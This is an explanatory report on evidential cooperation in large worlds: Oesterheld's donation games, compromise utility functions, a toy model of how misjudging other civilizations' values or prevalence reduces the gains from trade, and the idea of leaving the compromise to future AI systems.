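# Multiverse-wide cooperation when an agent is wrong about what other civilizations value

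## Cooperation between civilizations that cannot interact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Its proponents hold that an agent should give some help to the values of similar agents who live too far away for any signal to pass between them, because the agent's decision to help is evidence that those others help its values in turn. Oesterheld (2017) gave the idea its first long treatment in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, calling it multiverse-wide superrationality. In this literature, an agent's value system is what the agent wants to happen. Theorists treat it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the whole universe could go, with higher numbers for results the agent likes better.

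### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Everyone cares only about their own bank balance, and Hofstadter tells them in the letter that he picked them because they reason alike about strange problems like this one.

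If all twenty players send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets exactly $5 more by sending D than by sending C. This is the textbook argument for D, but if all twenty follow it, each gets only $5.

Now suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, in identical circumstances and reasoning deterministically. They all make the same choice, so the $43 and $0 outcomes cannot happen and the player is in effect choosing between $38 and $5. Small differences between the players (a forgotten childhood memory, a letter in another typeface) hardly change this. Larger differences make the player's choice weaker evidence about the others' choices, but the evidence need not be overwhelming to favor C. Let p be the probability that another player sends C if this player sends C, and q the probability that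 another player sends C if this player sends D. Sending C then yields $38p on average and sending D yields $38q + $5, so C yields more when p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13.

Hofstadter answered the charge that this reasoning is voodoo by comparing the choice to a division problem. Schoolchildren do not choose the answer to 507 divided by 13; they work it out, and any two who do so correctly get 39. Similarly, a player whose reasoning leads to C has evidence that others who reason the same way will also choose C. Such players are *correlated agents*, which means that each one's decision is evidence about what the others will decide, even though there is no causal contact between them.

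Causal decision theorists reject this because they hold that an agent should count only what its act causes, and sending C doesn't affect what the other players choose. If a player cooperated with her copies and collected $38, causal decision theorists would say that the copies would have cooperated anyway and that D would have earned her $43. Oesterheld concedes that no experiment can settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about the payoff of an act that nobody performed. He also cites a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, in which about 30% took the causal side on Newcomb's problem and about 20% took the other. Newcomb's problem is roughly equivalent to playing against one's own copy, so ECL begins from a contested premise that only a minority of the philosophers who picked a side accept. Causal decision theorists would bind themselves to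 cooperate before being copied, since this would cause their copies to cooperate, but that reasoning doesn't apply to civilizations that already exist elsewhere.

An older objection is that acting on correlations leads to silly behaviour. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself gives some protection against the abscesses. Someone who avoids gum because chewing it would suggest they have the gene is making a mistake. Oesterheld replies that a gene causes the correlation in this case, whereas in the donation game it arises because the players reason in the same way, and several decision theories treat the two cases differently. He adds that someone who gives up gum after reading a study of this link and thinking it over learns little from that choice about whether they have the gene, which presumably acts through cravings rather than through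 such reasoning.

When Hofstadter ran a game of this kind with friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. The cooperators he quotes gave reasons that had little to do with correlation: one flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Oesterheld infers that people who take the argument seriously do not correlate strongly with the average person.

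### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld acknowledges that the argument rarely has much force among humans. People deal with each other repeatedly, can reward and punish each other, and know a good deal about how others will behave. That knowledge breaks the evidential link between their choices. If a postal worker who has seen the replies tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect, the player's own choice is no longer evidence about what the others will do.

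Nobody on Earth has any information about the decisions of distant civilizations, and there may be an enormous number of them. Several theories in physics imply a universe or multiverse far larger than the part telescopes can reach, and a spatially infinite universe would be enough to contain that many. Large numbers make up for weak correlations between their decisions and ours. Suppose 99.99% of all agents' decisions are uncorrelated with ours, but a billion agents remain, and our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point. We should then expect ten million additional cooperators.

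The cooperators must also care about what happens in places they will never see. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who reason about such problems just as we do but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs cannot exist under our physics, so no one here can do anything for them.

The correlation must also extend to agents with different values, or there is nobody to trade with. Oesterheld argues that it does, because a decision method can serve any goal. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but disagree considerably about values, though two people are weak evidence for a claim about the multiverse. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not.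 A large population does not resolve this doubt, because it multiplies the benefits of serving one's own values as well as those of cooperating. Deciding to serve one's own values is also evidence that like-minded agents elsewhere are serving them.

Oesterheld's central example assumes this correlation between two agents who live far apart. The first cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it is left. Further work on suffering would add 1 unit to her own utility, while the same effort could add 100 units to the utility of agents elsewhere who also care about other things, for instance by founding a society whose members live happily, make interesting art and do science. The second agent cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world already has most of the interesting things it could have, but it also has wars, loneliness and wild animals in distress,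 which she could relieve with little effort. If each agent follows the rule of serving others' goals whenever this helps them much more than it sets back her own, each gives up a little and receives a lot. The *gains from trade* are what a value system gets under this compromise beyond what it would get if everyone served only their own values.

The figures 1 and 100 are stipulations that rely on being able to compare units of utility between agents. Oesterheld makes the same assumption when he applies the argument to a perfectly symmetrical case. Let n perfectly correlated agents each choose between producing b units for themselves and producing c units for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them give, there are n gifts and each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one of them, so each can expect k × c units. Giving is therefore better whenever k × c is greater than b.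 This condition does not depend on the size of the population, and it gives no special weight to the agent's own values.

Some pairs of agents have nothing to gain from cooperating. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel, no trade would benefit both. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, since most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

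### The compromise utility function

Real agents are not in symmetrical positions. They have different resources and opportunities, so it is unclear what one agent's particular act of help is evidence for. Oesterheld's solution is for all the cooperators to adopt one common standard, a *compromise utility function*, and for each to do whatever scores best on it in their own part of the universe.

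A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi gives this function its shape. Assume that the cooperators' preferences, and those of the compromise, obey the usual axioms of expected utility. Assume also that whenever every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then, apart from the arbitrary choice of a zero point and a unit, the compromise utility function U must be a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions:

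U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ, with no λ below zero.

Each λ is a *weight*, the factor by which one value system counts.

A shared standard would be of little use if acting on it required a shared plan, since agents who cannot communicate cannot divide up tasks. Here the lack of contact helps. Many utility functions add up across places: an agent who wants as much happiness as possible can take the happiness produced in each region and sum it. In symbols, if aⱼ is what agent j does in its own region, then

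uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ).

When every cooperator's utility function is a sum of local terms like this, U is too. Agent j then only needs to maximize λ₁u₁ⱼ(aⱼ) + … + λₙuₙⱼ(aⱼ), the weighted value of what happens locally, and can ignore what anyone else is doing. Some value systems cannot be split up this way. Someone who wants the universe to contain at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and places no value on a second, cannot tell how much a local proof is worth without knowing whether anyone else has found one. Average happiness is not a sum of local terms either.

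Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so an agent could put all the weight on its own values and still satisfy it. Oesterheld argues against any bias towards one's own values. For example, two agents might each, at some point, be able to keep x units or give the other slightly more than x. If both favor their own values even slightly, in some cases both will keep their units and end up with less than if both had given. He is only moderately confident that biased weights always lead to this kind of waste, and has no general proof.

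Setting all the weights to 1 does not make them neutral, because a utility function has no natural unit. Multiply one by 100 and it describes exactly the same preferences, but it now counts a hundred times as much in the sum. Rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1 cures that and creates another trouble. A millionaire who enters a compromise with a beggar on those terms devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little back, so she would do better to stay out. Oesterheld therefore proposes to choose the weights so that every cooperator gains equally, where the gain of agent i is

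E[uᵢ if everyone maximizes U] − E[uᵢ if there is no compromise],

and E stands for the expected value. Equal gains make the compromise equally attractive to all.

Oesterheld acknowledges that this condition is underspecified. It is not obvious that "no compromise" is the right baseline. The condition still requires comparing utilities between agents, although a mistake there does less damage than before, because it redistributes the gains but leaves everyone with some. In some cases, no set of weights gives everyone a gain. The formula also leaves out *prevalence*, the share of correlated, cooperating agents who hold a given value system. Oesterheld thinks gains should probably be proportional to the resources that a value system's holders contribute, because otherwise the holder of a very common value system has little reason to join. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein,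 2023) treats the question as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Treutlein suggests that the parties might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains, but finds that a subset of the cooperators can sometimes do better by breaking away. In several of his toy examples, the gains also shrink as an agent's belief in the other party falls.

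### Help without repayment, and without a deal

In ordinary cooperation one helps those who can help back. ECL has no such requirement, and Oesterheld shows why with a variant of the donation game. Six players sit in a circle. Sending C gives $5 to the next player, and sending D gives $2 to oneself. No player can repay their benefactor, yet if their decisions correlate strongly enough, each does better by sending C, because the player behind probably sends C as well. The same holds on a long ladder of players who do not know their positions. (If they do know, the first player has nobody behind her and defects, the second player foresees this and defects, and cooperation can unravel all the way down.)

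*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a short introduction on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog to Oesterheld's paper, gives the practical rule that an agent should benefit whichever value system it is best placed to benefit, and expect that whoever is best placed to benefit its own values will do the same. Oesterheld thinks it is safe to exclude only agents who do not cooperate on this basis at all. If an agent looks for further reasons to exclude others, that is evidence that others are looking for reasons to exclude it.

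ECL is easy to confuse with *acausal trade*. Fox's *Gems from the wiki acausal trade* defines this as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate. In the narrower sense of the term, each agent models the other's decision procedure and helps only if it predicts that the other will help too. According to the entry *Acausal trade* on the forum LessWrong, each agent cooperates because it knows that the other can somehow predict its behaviour. Such a conditional deal with a particular partner is technically demanding. To predict the first agent, the second must predict the first agent's prediction of the second, and so on without end, unless something like a mathematical proof about the other's program stops the regress. Writers on the subject mostly have superintelligent machines in mind.

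Someone who practises ECL does not model any particular partner. As CLR explains, their own decision already serves as the prediction for everyone who reasons in a relevantly similar way. Humans could therefore practise ECL now. Unlike conditional trade, however, ECL requires assuming that one's decision is informative about agents who reason alike but want different things.

### What the agent has to fill in

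In the donation game, every player knows that the other nineteen exist and want money. The suffering-reducer in Oesterheld's example knows nothing comparable. To write down her compromise utility function, she needs to know which value systems correlated agents hold, in enough detail to tell what would help them. She also needs a weight for each value system, which depends on how common it is and how much its holders stand to gain. Oesterheld lists knowable values among the preconditions of the scheme. He thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution offers at least weak evidence about them. He also thinks ignorance doesn't justify falling back on one's own values, since nobody knows how common those are either.

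An agent who cooperates with civilizations she cannot interact with gets no feedback from them about her mistakes. If she founds a society of happy artists for their sake and none of them wanted one, she will not hear any complaint. If the agents she had in mind are a thousand times rarer than she supposed, she will not learn that from them either. Apart from her own utility function, every term in the sum she maximizes comes from an estimate that she cannot check against the agents it describes.

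## How a wrong estimate of others' values changes the outcome

An agent who wants to reduce suffering, but founds a society of happy artists to benefit distant agents who value one, can be wrong in four ways. Those agents may value something else, such as scientific discovery. They may value what she supposes but make up only 2% of her fellow cooperators, rather than the 40% she assumed. They may be numerous but reason so differently from her that her choice is no evidence about theirs. Or there may be no agents with such values.

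Mistakes about content, prevalence, correlation and existence affect different parts of the compromise utility function U = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ. A mistake about content gets one of the utility functions uᵢ wrong, and a mistake about prevalence gets one of the weights λᵢ wrong. A mistake about correlation or existence leaves a term in the sum that doesn't belong there. The agent is then helping a *phantom partner*, a supposed cooperator who does not exist or whose decision is not correlated with hers. If the partner exists, the help benefits its values, but she can expect nothing in return. If it does not exist, the help is wasted unless someone else happens to want the same thing.

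A value system could have many holders but few who are correlated cooperators, and it is easy to confuse the two numbers. Oesterheld says that it does not matter if cooperators also benefit many free riders. This is right when the free riders share some cooperator's values, because serving a value system once benefits everyone who holds it. But an agent who weights value systems by counting all their holders will give too much weight to those held mainly by free riders.

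### A model with two value systems

A simple model, invented for this report, illustrates how much such mistakes can reduce value. Each civilization divides one unit of resources between value systems A and B. A value system that receives a share x of a civilization's resources gets √x units of value from that civilization, and its overall result is the average across all civilizations. The square root gives diminishing returns, so a quarter of a civilization's resources produces half as much value as all of them.

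Half of the civilizations hold value system A and half hold B. Without trade, each civilization spends everything on its own values, so A and B each get 1 from half of the civilizations and 0 from the other half, an average of 0.5. If every civilization splits its resources equally between A and B, each value system gets √0.5, or about 0.707.

The general case has n value systems with true prevalences p₁, …, pₙ. A civilization does not know these, so it uses its estimates q₁, …, qₙ as weights and chooses shares x₁, …, xₙ, adding up to 1, to maximize

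q₁√x₁ + q₂√x₂ + … + qₙ√xₙ.

At the best division, a little more of the resources must add the same weighted value wherever it goes, or the civilization could do better by moving some. That makes √xᵢ proportional to qᵢ. Since the shares add up to 1,

√xᵢ = qᵢ / |q|, where |q| = √(q₁² + … + qₙ²).

To see how good this division really is, weight the results by the true prevalences. This gives

(p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ) / |q|,

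which reaches its maximum, |p|, when the estimates are correct. Dividing the actual value by the maximum gives

(p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ) / (|p| |q|) = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between p and q, drawn as arrows from the origin. The share of the achievable compromise value that a civilization keeps is therefore the cosine of the angle between the true prevalences and its estimates.

Value system i gets pᵢ without trade and pᵢ/|p| under the correct compromise, which uses prevalences as weights. Every value system's result grows by the same factor, so the gains from trade are proportional to prevalence. This is consistent with Oesterheld's suggestion that gains should be distributed according to the resources contributed.

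For a small angle θ in radians, the cosine is about 1 − θ²/2, so small errors cause very little loss, and halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The table gives the results for A and B when half of the civilizations hold each.

| Weights used | A gets | B gets | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B | 0.707 | 0.707 | 100% |
| All use 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B | 0.832 | 0.555 | 98% |
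| All use 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B | 0.970 | 0.243 | 86% |
| Each assigns 0.8 to itself | 0.606 | 0.606 | 86% |
| Each assigns 1 to itself (no trade) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 71% |

The last column understates how serious the errors are. Civilizations that never trade achieve 71% of the best total, so cooperation can add only the remaining 29 points. A 14% fall in the total therefore eliminates about half of the gains from trade.

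### Who bears the loss

Two rows of the table have the same total but very different results for B. In one, every civilization believes that A is four times as common as B, and B gets 0.243, less than half of the 0.5 it would have had without trade. In the other, each type believes that it is four times as common as the other type, as it might if it assumed that others' values resemble its own (an error known as projection). Each type still gets about half of the possible gain from trade, ending with 0.606.

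If everyone estimates B's prevalence at less than about 37%, B does worse than it would without trade. Yet even at that threshold, the total is still within 4% of its maximum.

The civilizations that hold B have no way to notice, because they share the mistaken estimate. They think that only a fifth of civilizations hold B and that B would get 0.2 without trade, so 0.243 looks like a gain of about a fifth and they join willingly. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* describes a joint policy that is Pareto-optimal by each participant's own beliefs, meaning that the participants believe no alternative would make one of them better off and none worse off. The lopsided compromise meets this standard even though all the participants share the same mistaken belief.

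However, an agent that ends up worse off has not necessarily made a mistake. Oesterheld describes two agents who will share the output of a cake machine. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the reverse preference. Tomorrow each can press one of two buttons. The first gives the presser some cake, and the second gives the other agent 20% more than that. They do not yet know which flavor the machine makes.

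Suppose a helping of cake is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavor and 1 to an agent who doesn't. If both agents keep their own cake, one gets 2 and the other 1, so at even odds each expects 1.5. If they give both utility functions equal weight, all the cake goes to whoever prefers that day's flavor. That agent gets 4.4 and the other gets nothing, so each expects 2.2 beforehand. They could instead adjust the weights after learning the flavor, so that both do better than if they kept their own cake. Each would then send cake to the other, and they would get 2.4 and 1.2, but the expectation beforehand would drop to 1.8. Oesterheld concludes that both should commit to equal weights in advance, even though one of them will regret it.

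In the case where B gets 0.243, the mistake reduces the total as well as redistributing it. A civilization that thought itself equally likely to hold A or B would expect 0.606 under the mistaken weights and 0.707 under the correct ones, compared with 0.5 without trade. It would therefore still gain from joining a badly biased compromise, but civilizations that know they hold B, and know the true prevalences, would do better to stay out.

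### Wrong about content, correlation or existence

The examples so far assume that each side knows exactly what the other wants. Suppose instead that all civilizations split their resources equally between the two value systems, but what each spends on the other's values achieves only a fraction k of what the holders of those values could achieve with the same resources. Each value system then gets 0.354 from its own holders and k times 0.354 from the others. The total exceeds 0.5, the result without trade, only if k is above about 0.41. If the help achieves nothing, both sides end up with 0.354. If the recipients dislike what they get, k is negative and the result is below 0.354.

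A civilization that knows how poorly it understands its partner can avoid this loss by giving less. If both sides count a unit of intended help as worth k, each gets 0.5 × √(1 + k²), which is never below 0.5. Similarly, Oesterheld writes that a value system will not influence an agent's decisions much if the agent is very uncertain about its content, even if its weight is high. So a mistake about a value system's content does the most damage when the agent is confident about that content.

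The content of the partners' values also includes how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Oesterheld imagines two equally powerful agents. One cares overwhelmingly about a state of the world that is rarely possible, while the other divides all outcomes into good and bad and wants a good one. If the compromise rescales both utility functions to run from 0 to 1, an ordinary decision can change the second agent's utility a lot and the first agent's hardly at all, so the second agent's preferences determine nearly every decision. Someone who knew what both agents wanted most, and gave them equal weight on this scale, would still neglect the first.

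An agent that is wrong about correlation can give resources away and get nothing in return. If the civilizations that hold A split their resources equally while those that hold B keep all of theirs, A gets 0.354 and B gets 0.854. The total is higher than it would be without trade, but A's holders end up with 29% less than if they had stayed out. If A's holders all act alike, and their splitting raises the probability that B's holders split by r, A's holders gain only if r exceeds 0.41. The threshold for k is the same, because a partner who helps 41% of the time is worth as much on average as one whose help is 41% effective. Giving away a smaller share would require less correlation to be worthwhile.

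If DiGiovanni is right that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, r is low for every partner with different values, and learning more about what those partners want would not raise it. To find a policy that each participant expects to benefit from, Finnveden also has to estimate how much influence the others think they have on him and on one another. An agent could be right about the actual correlations and still pick a policy that its partners have no reason to follow.

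A negative correlation, where an agent's cooperating makes others more likely to defect, would be worse than no correlation. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to be common. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about multiverse-wide cooperation cooperate. If she learns that one of these agents, chosen at random, cooperates, she should presumably raise her estimate a little, whereas a negative correlation would require her to lower it.

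Oesterheld also points out a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated agents' choices can be. If one agent always does the opposite of a second, and the second always does the opposite of a third, the first and third must act alike, so three agents cannot all be perfect opposites. If cooperating is scored as 1 and defecting as 0, the covariance of two agents' choices measures how far they vary together. Averaged over all pairs among n agents, it can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. As he recognizes, this limit applies to averages, so it is less reassuring for an agent with reason to think itself unusual.

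The simplest case is a mistake about whether anyone holds a value. If nobody holds B, the true prevalences are 1 for A and 0 for B. Civilizations that split their resources equally get 0.707 for A instead of 1. If they estimate B's prevalence at 20%, they lose only 3%. These figures depend on the square root, under which the last few percent of spending on A adds very little.

### Choices that cannot be split

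Many decisions do not allow a gradual division. Suppose a civilization must choose between option X, which gives 10 units to its own values, and option Y, which gives 30 units to a partner's. Only these two value systems exist among the cooperators, and the partner's has prevalence p. With prevalences as weights, X scores 10(1 − p) and Y scores 30p. Y is better when

30p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 25%.

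If the true prevalence is 10% but the civilization estimates 40%, it thinks that X scores 6 and Y scores 12, so it picks Y. Y actually scores 3, and X would have scored 9, so the mistake loses two thirds of the achievable value. The opposite mistake, estimating 10% when the truth is 40%, loses half.

The size of the error matters less here than whether it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. Estimating 90% when the truth is 30% does no harm, because Y is the right choice either way. Estimating 26% when the truth is 24% leads to the wrong choice but loses only about 5%, because the two options are nearly equal in value near the threshold. Losses are largest when the estimate is on the wrong side and the true prevalence is far from 25%.

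Something similar happens when resources can be split but returns hardly diminish. In the earlier example, where half of the civilizations hold A and half hold B, replacing the square root with the power 0.9 makes value almost proportional to resources. If everyone uses weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A receives 98% of all resources. The value B gets is 0.026, compared with 0.536 under an equal split. The civilizations achieve only about 14% of the total possible gains from trade, compared with 93% for the same weights under the square root.

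When returns are fully proportional, the compromise can leave someone with nothing even if nobody has made a mistake. In another of Oesterheld's cake examples, three players have two strawberry and four vanilla cakes between them. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives each flavor to the player whose weighted utility for it is highest. Since there are only two flavors, at least one player gets no cake unless there is a tie. Some redistributions would leave all three better off, but no set of weights reliably leads to one.

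The result can also be sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose a player's less-liked flavor counts as 1 unit (for player 3, both flavors count as 1), and the weights of players 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 2. Players 1 and 3 then tie for the vanilla. Lowering player 3's weight to 1.9 gives all four vanilla cakes to player 1, while raising it to 2.1 gives them all to player 3.

This matters for civilizations that must reach the same compromise separately. Finnveden wants a joint policy to be either a natural point for everyone to settle on or robust when other agents' approximations lead them to somewhat different policies. A division under the square root is robust in this sense. Near a threshold, two civilizations whose estimates differ by a percentage point can do opposite things, although with X and Y neither loses much.

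### Shared and independent errors

In the model, opposite mistakes cancel only in part, even in a very large universe where some civilizations overrate A and others overrate B. Suppose half of all civilizations, regardless of type, use weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the other half use the reverse. Both value systems get 0.606, so neither comes out ahead. But the total is 14% below its maximum, because every civilization has divided its own resources badly and another's opposite mistake doesn't correct that. If the civilizations could pool their estimates before acting, they would arrive at 0.5 and 0.5 and lose nothing.

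Independent errors make the outcome more predictable. In the earlier choice between X and Y, with a true prevalence of 10%, suppose that each civilization has a one-in-five chance of estimating the prevalence above 25%. If the errors are independent, about a fifth of a large population picks Y and the average score is very close to 7.8. If either all civilizations make the same error or none does, the average score has a four-in-five chance of being 9 and a one-in-five chance of being 3. The expected score is 7.8 in both cases, so the difference matters only to a risk-averse agent.

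Whether someone who accepts ECL can be risk-averse is disputed. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory, which counts a choice as evidence about what others do, leads to risk neutrality, at least in moral decisions and on plausible empirical assumptions. In his opening example, a rescuer can either save one person from drowning for certain or spin a roulette wheel for a 1 in 37 chance of saving 37. A risk-averse rescuer prefers the certain rescue.

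A gamble carries little overall risk when many agents take it independently. Suppose that spinning the wheel is evidence that 37 million similar agents are spinning theirs, and that the wheels are independent. About a million of them will win and together save about 37 million people, almost exactly as many as if each had made the certain rescue. But if a single spin settled the outcome for all of them, they would have a 36 in 37 chance of saving nobody.

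Oesterheld also relies on independence when he argues that ECL is not a bet on a tiny probability. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, a small chance of influencing each of many agents makes it very likely that one influences some of them, if their decisions are mostly independent. This argument concerns how many agents cooperate, and they could all still have the same wrong idea of what the others want.

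Agents are likely to share mistakes of that kind, because they are correlated through reasoning in similar ways, and they all have little evidence to reason from. They may still reach different estimates. If they all tend to overrate their own values, they make opposite errors about A and B and spread the loss evenly, as in the fourth row of the table. B's holders bear the loss if all the agents, including B's holders, tend to favor A, as in the third row.

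A commenter on Wilkinson's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that distant outcomes are not independent enough for his argument. The commenter expects an infinite universe to contain infinitely many nearly identical agents in nearly identical situations, so the correlations between their outcomes do not fall to zero. Many agents are also uncertain about the same facts, such as how common aliens are or what consciousness requires. One can assume an answer to each of these questions and then average over the agents, but different answers may favor different options, and the option with the highest expected value may turn out to be among the worst. The commenter still guesses that the argument gives some reason to be less risk-averse, but doesn't know how much.

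The true prevalence of a value system is a shared unknown of this kind. Suppose a civilization thinks the prevalence of its partner's values is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. At 10%, X scores 9 and Y scores 3; at 40%, X scores 6 and Y scores 12. Both options average 7.5, so a risk-neutral civilization is indifferent and a risk-averse one picks X. Adding more correlated civilizations does not bring Y's two possible scores closer together, because the same prevalence holds for all of them.

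## The case for compromising despite ignorance

Because there are so many ways to get other civilizations' values wrong, an agent might decide to ignore them until she knows more. Oesterheld anticipates the objection that all claims about what extraterrestrials value are speculative, and that perhaps nobody will ever be certain enough of how common a particular foreign value system is to justify spending resources on it. If so, the objection goes, an agent should in practice serve only her own values.

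He replies that some ways of cooperating require very little knowledge of what others want. His main reply, though, is that the objection is invalid, because people don't know how common their own values are either.

### No privileged place for one's own values

If ECL is right, an agent best serves her own values across the universe by maximizing the compromise utility function locally. Oesterheld points out that this still holds when she is unsure what the function contains and has to estimate it. Someone who wants her to serve only her own values must therefore show that those values dominate the estimate because every other value system is so uncertain that it adds almost nothing.

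Oesterheld grants that someone from a planet where everyone had the same values would be justified in giving little weight to any other specific value system, even if she believed that others existed somewhere. But people on Earth can see that their neighbors care about different things. Whatever values a person holds, others are probably about as common on Earth. She doesn't know whether those are common elsewhere, but she has no prior reason to think that her own are more common. Oesterheld concludes that serving only one's own values is a poor way to maximize the compromise utility function, and therefore a poor way to promote those values in the universe at large.

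Suppose a woman who wants to reduce suffering can name nine other value systems with as many adherents on Earth as hers, and has no idea which of the ten are common elsewhere. She thinks the ten together account for only a fifth of correlated cooperators. She should then expect 2% of cooperators to share her values, 18% to hold one of the other nine, and 80% to hold values she cannot name. Her ignorance of that 80% lowers the expected shares of all ten by the same factor, so it gives her no reason to favor her own values over the other nine.

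The argument is strongest for values that somebody on Earth already holds. The diversity of human values counts against favoring one human value system over another, and suggests that the values of evolved beings elsewhere vary too. But we can't infer from it which values exist that no human holds.

### Leaving the details to better-informed successors

Oesterheld admits that ECL currently gives no usable advice on questions such as abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty. But some actions are worthwhile whatever the compromise utility function contains, as long as future agents will be able to find out what it contains. People can research what cooperators value, or persuade others to cooperate. He reckons that someone who persuades two others has already doubled the impact she would have had by cooperating alone. Persuasion stops working once everyone willing to consider such a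 speculative idea has heard it.

He sees more promise in ensuring that future superintelligent AI systems work out the compromise themselves. Such a system could correct human mistakes about the right compromise, and it could stop devoting resources to other agents if it discovered that there are none. Building the compromise values directly into the system would provide neither safeguard.

The main task would be to get the AI to reason according to the right decision theory. Its designers would not have to program one in explicitly, since it might result from choices about the AI's architecture, but they would need to know how those choices affect it. Even then, the AI might not cooperate, because it might be unable to infer that places it cannot observe exist, might never think of cooperating with other civilizations, or might not care what happens so far away. Oesterheld thinks these things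 would be harder to influence than the AI's decision theory.

Oesterheld argues that an AI's original values still matter even though it would adopt the compromise whatever it wanted at first. Those values help determine what the compromise is. If m equally powerful civilizations each build an AI and all the AIs join the compromise, each civilization has a 1/m influence on the goals of m AIs, which adds up to the same influence as choosing the goals of one AI outright. He is not certain of this, since AIs that all wanted paperclips might still give extra weight to the beings who once held power, though he calls this only an intuition.

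The case for delegation depends on successors understanding distant values much better than people do now. They will not receive signals from those civilizations either, but they could develop better theories of how minds and cultures evolve, run simulations, or study any aliens close enough to observe. These methods would help only if distant values follow patterns they can discover locally.

Some kinds of learning could also undermine cooperation. An agent who learns whether a compromise benefits her, or whether others cooperate, may lose her reason to take part, as in the earlier examples of the cake machine and the postal worker. A civilization that delegates to its successors would therefore want them to learn what others value but remain bound by a commitment it made in ignorance.

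Such a commitment need not list any values. A civilization could resolve to promote the combined values of all who cooperate on the same basis, and leave its successors to work out what those values are. Civilizations with very different resources could all make this resolution, so a civilization that makes it plausibly gets better evidence of what the others do than it would from undertaking any concrete project. Each would then benefit from the others' successors, even if its own successors failed to carry out the plan.

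### Concerns that many agents probably share

Oesterheld also recommends some actions that require only weak knowledge of others' values. Extraterrestrials surely care less than humans about the Bible or the United States. Many of them probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents, such as innocent ones who can return a favor. People who practise ECL should perhaps give such widely shared concerns extra weight. They could also try to moderate values that look extreme by the standards of most cooperators. For example, utilitarians care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about other things too, though he admits it is unclear which things and how much.

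Another possibility is to prevent premature death, suffering, war and extinction, which are bad according to nearly all value systems, though these differ on which future is best. Oesterheld therefore thinks that safety research aimed at avoiding the worst outcomes of advanced AI could benefit many cooperators. He doubts that this research would be a top priority, and notes that researchers have found it hard to make concrete.

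Shared concerns might deserve more resources because progress on them benefits many agents at once. Suppose 100 agents have equal weights, and each cares half about justice, welfare and freedom and half about something no other agent values. One unit of progress on the shared concerns is worth half a unit to each agent, or 50 units in total, while one unit of progress on a private concern is worth half a unit to one agent. The private concerns still make up half of the total weight, but a single action can rarely serve many of them.

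Oesterheld thinks this argument is weaker than it first appears because it treats each agent's values as a weighted sum. Most people probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold, so shifting resources to shared concerns could leave those below the threshold worse off. It would certainly hurt agents with only private concerns.

However, private concerns often have opponents. Many people like Marxism, Islam or the United States, and many others dislike them, so it is unclear whether the compromise utility function would favor any of the three. Some shared concerns, such as preserving cultural heritage, also protect local ones. Oesterheld thinks the desire to preserve heritage is usually weak, since few people would continue human sacrifice for the sake of tradition. He tentatively concludes that shared concerns may become somewhat more important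 under ECL.

### A model of cooperation under uncertainty

In a model written in 2018 and revised in 2023, Treutlein worked out what cooperators would have to believe about each other for a compromise to benefit them all. Each player is a civilization in its own universe. A player's type specifies what it values and how much it can do for the values of every type. All players know the common prior, which gives the probability of each combination of types. Each player observes its own type and updates its beliefs about the others' types.

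Let p(s | t) be the probability that a player of type t then assigns to any other player being of type s. Let g(s, t) be the value that a player of type s produces for type t. If utilities add up across n universes, and if only the players' types matter, a player of type t can expect

g(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) g(s, t),

where the sum runs over all types s, including t itself.

The term before the plus sign is what the player does for itself, which hardly matters when n is large. The player's own sacrifice is therefore negligible, but the sacrifices of all the other players of its type are not. The player gains from a compromise if the help it expects from other types exceeds what players of its own type give up, with each side weighted by how common the player believes those types are. A player who is certain that everyone shares its type has nothing to gain. Treutlein shows that the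 model can also represent doubts about whether other types cooperate on this basis, by giving those types less weight.

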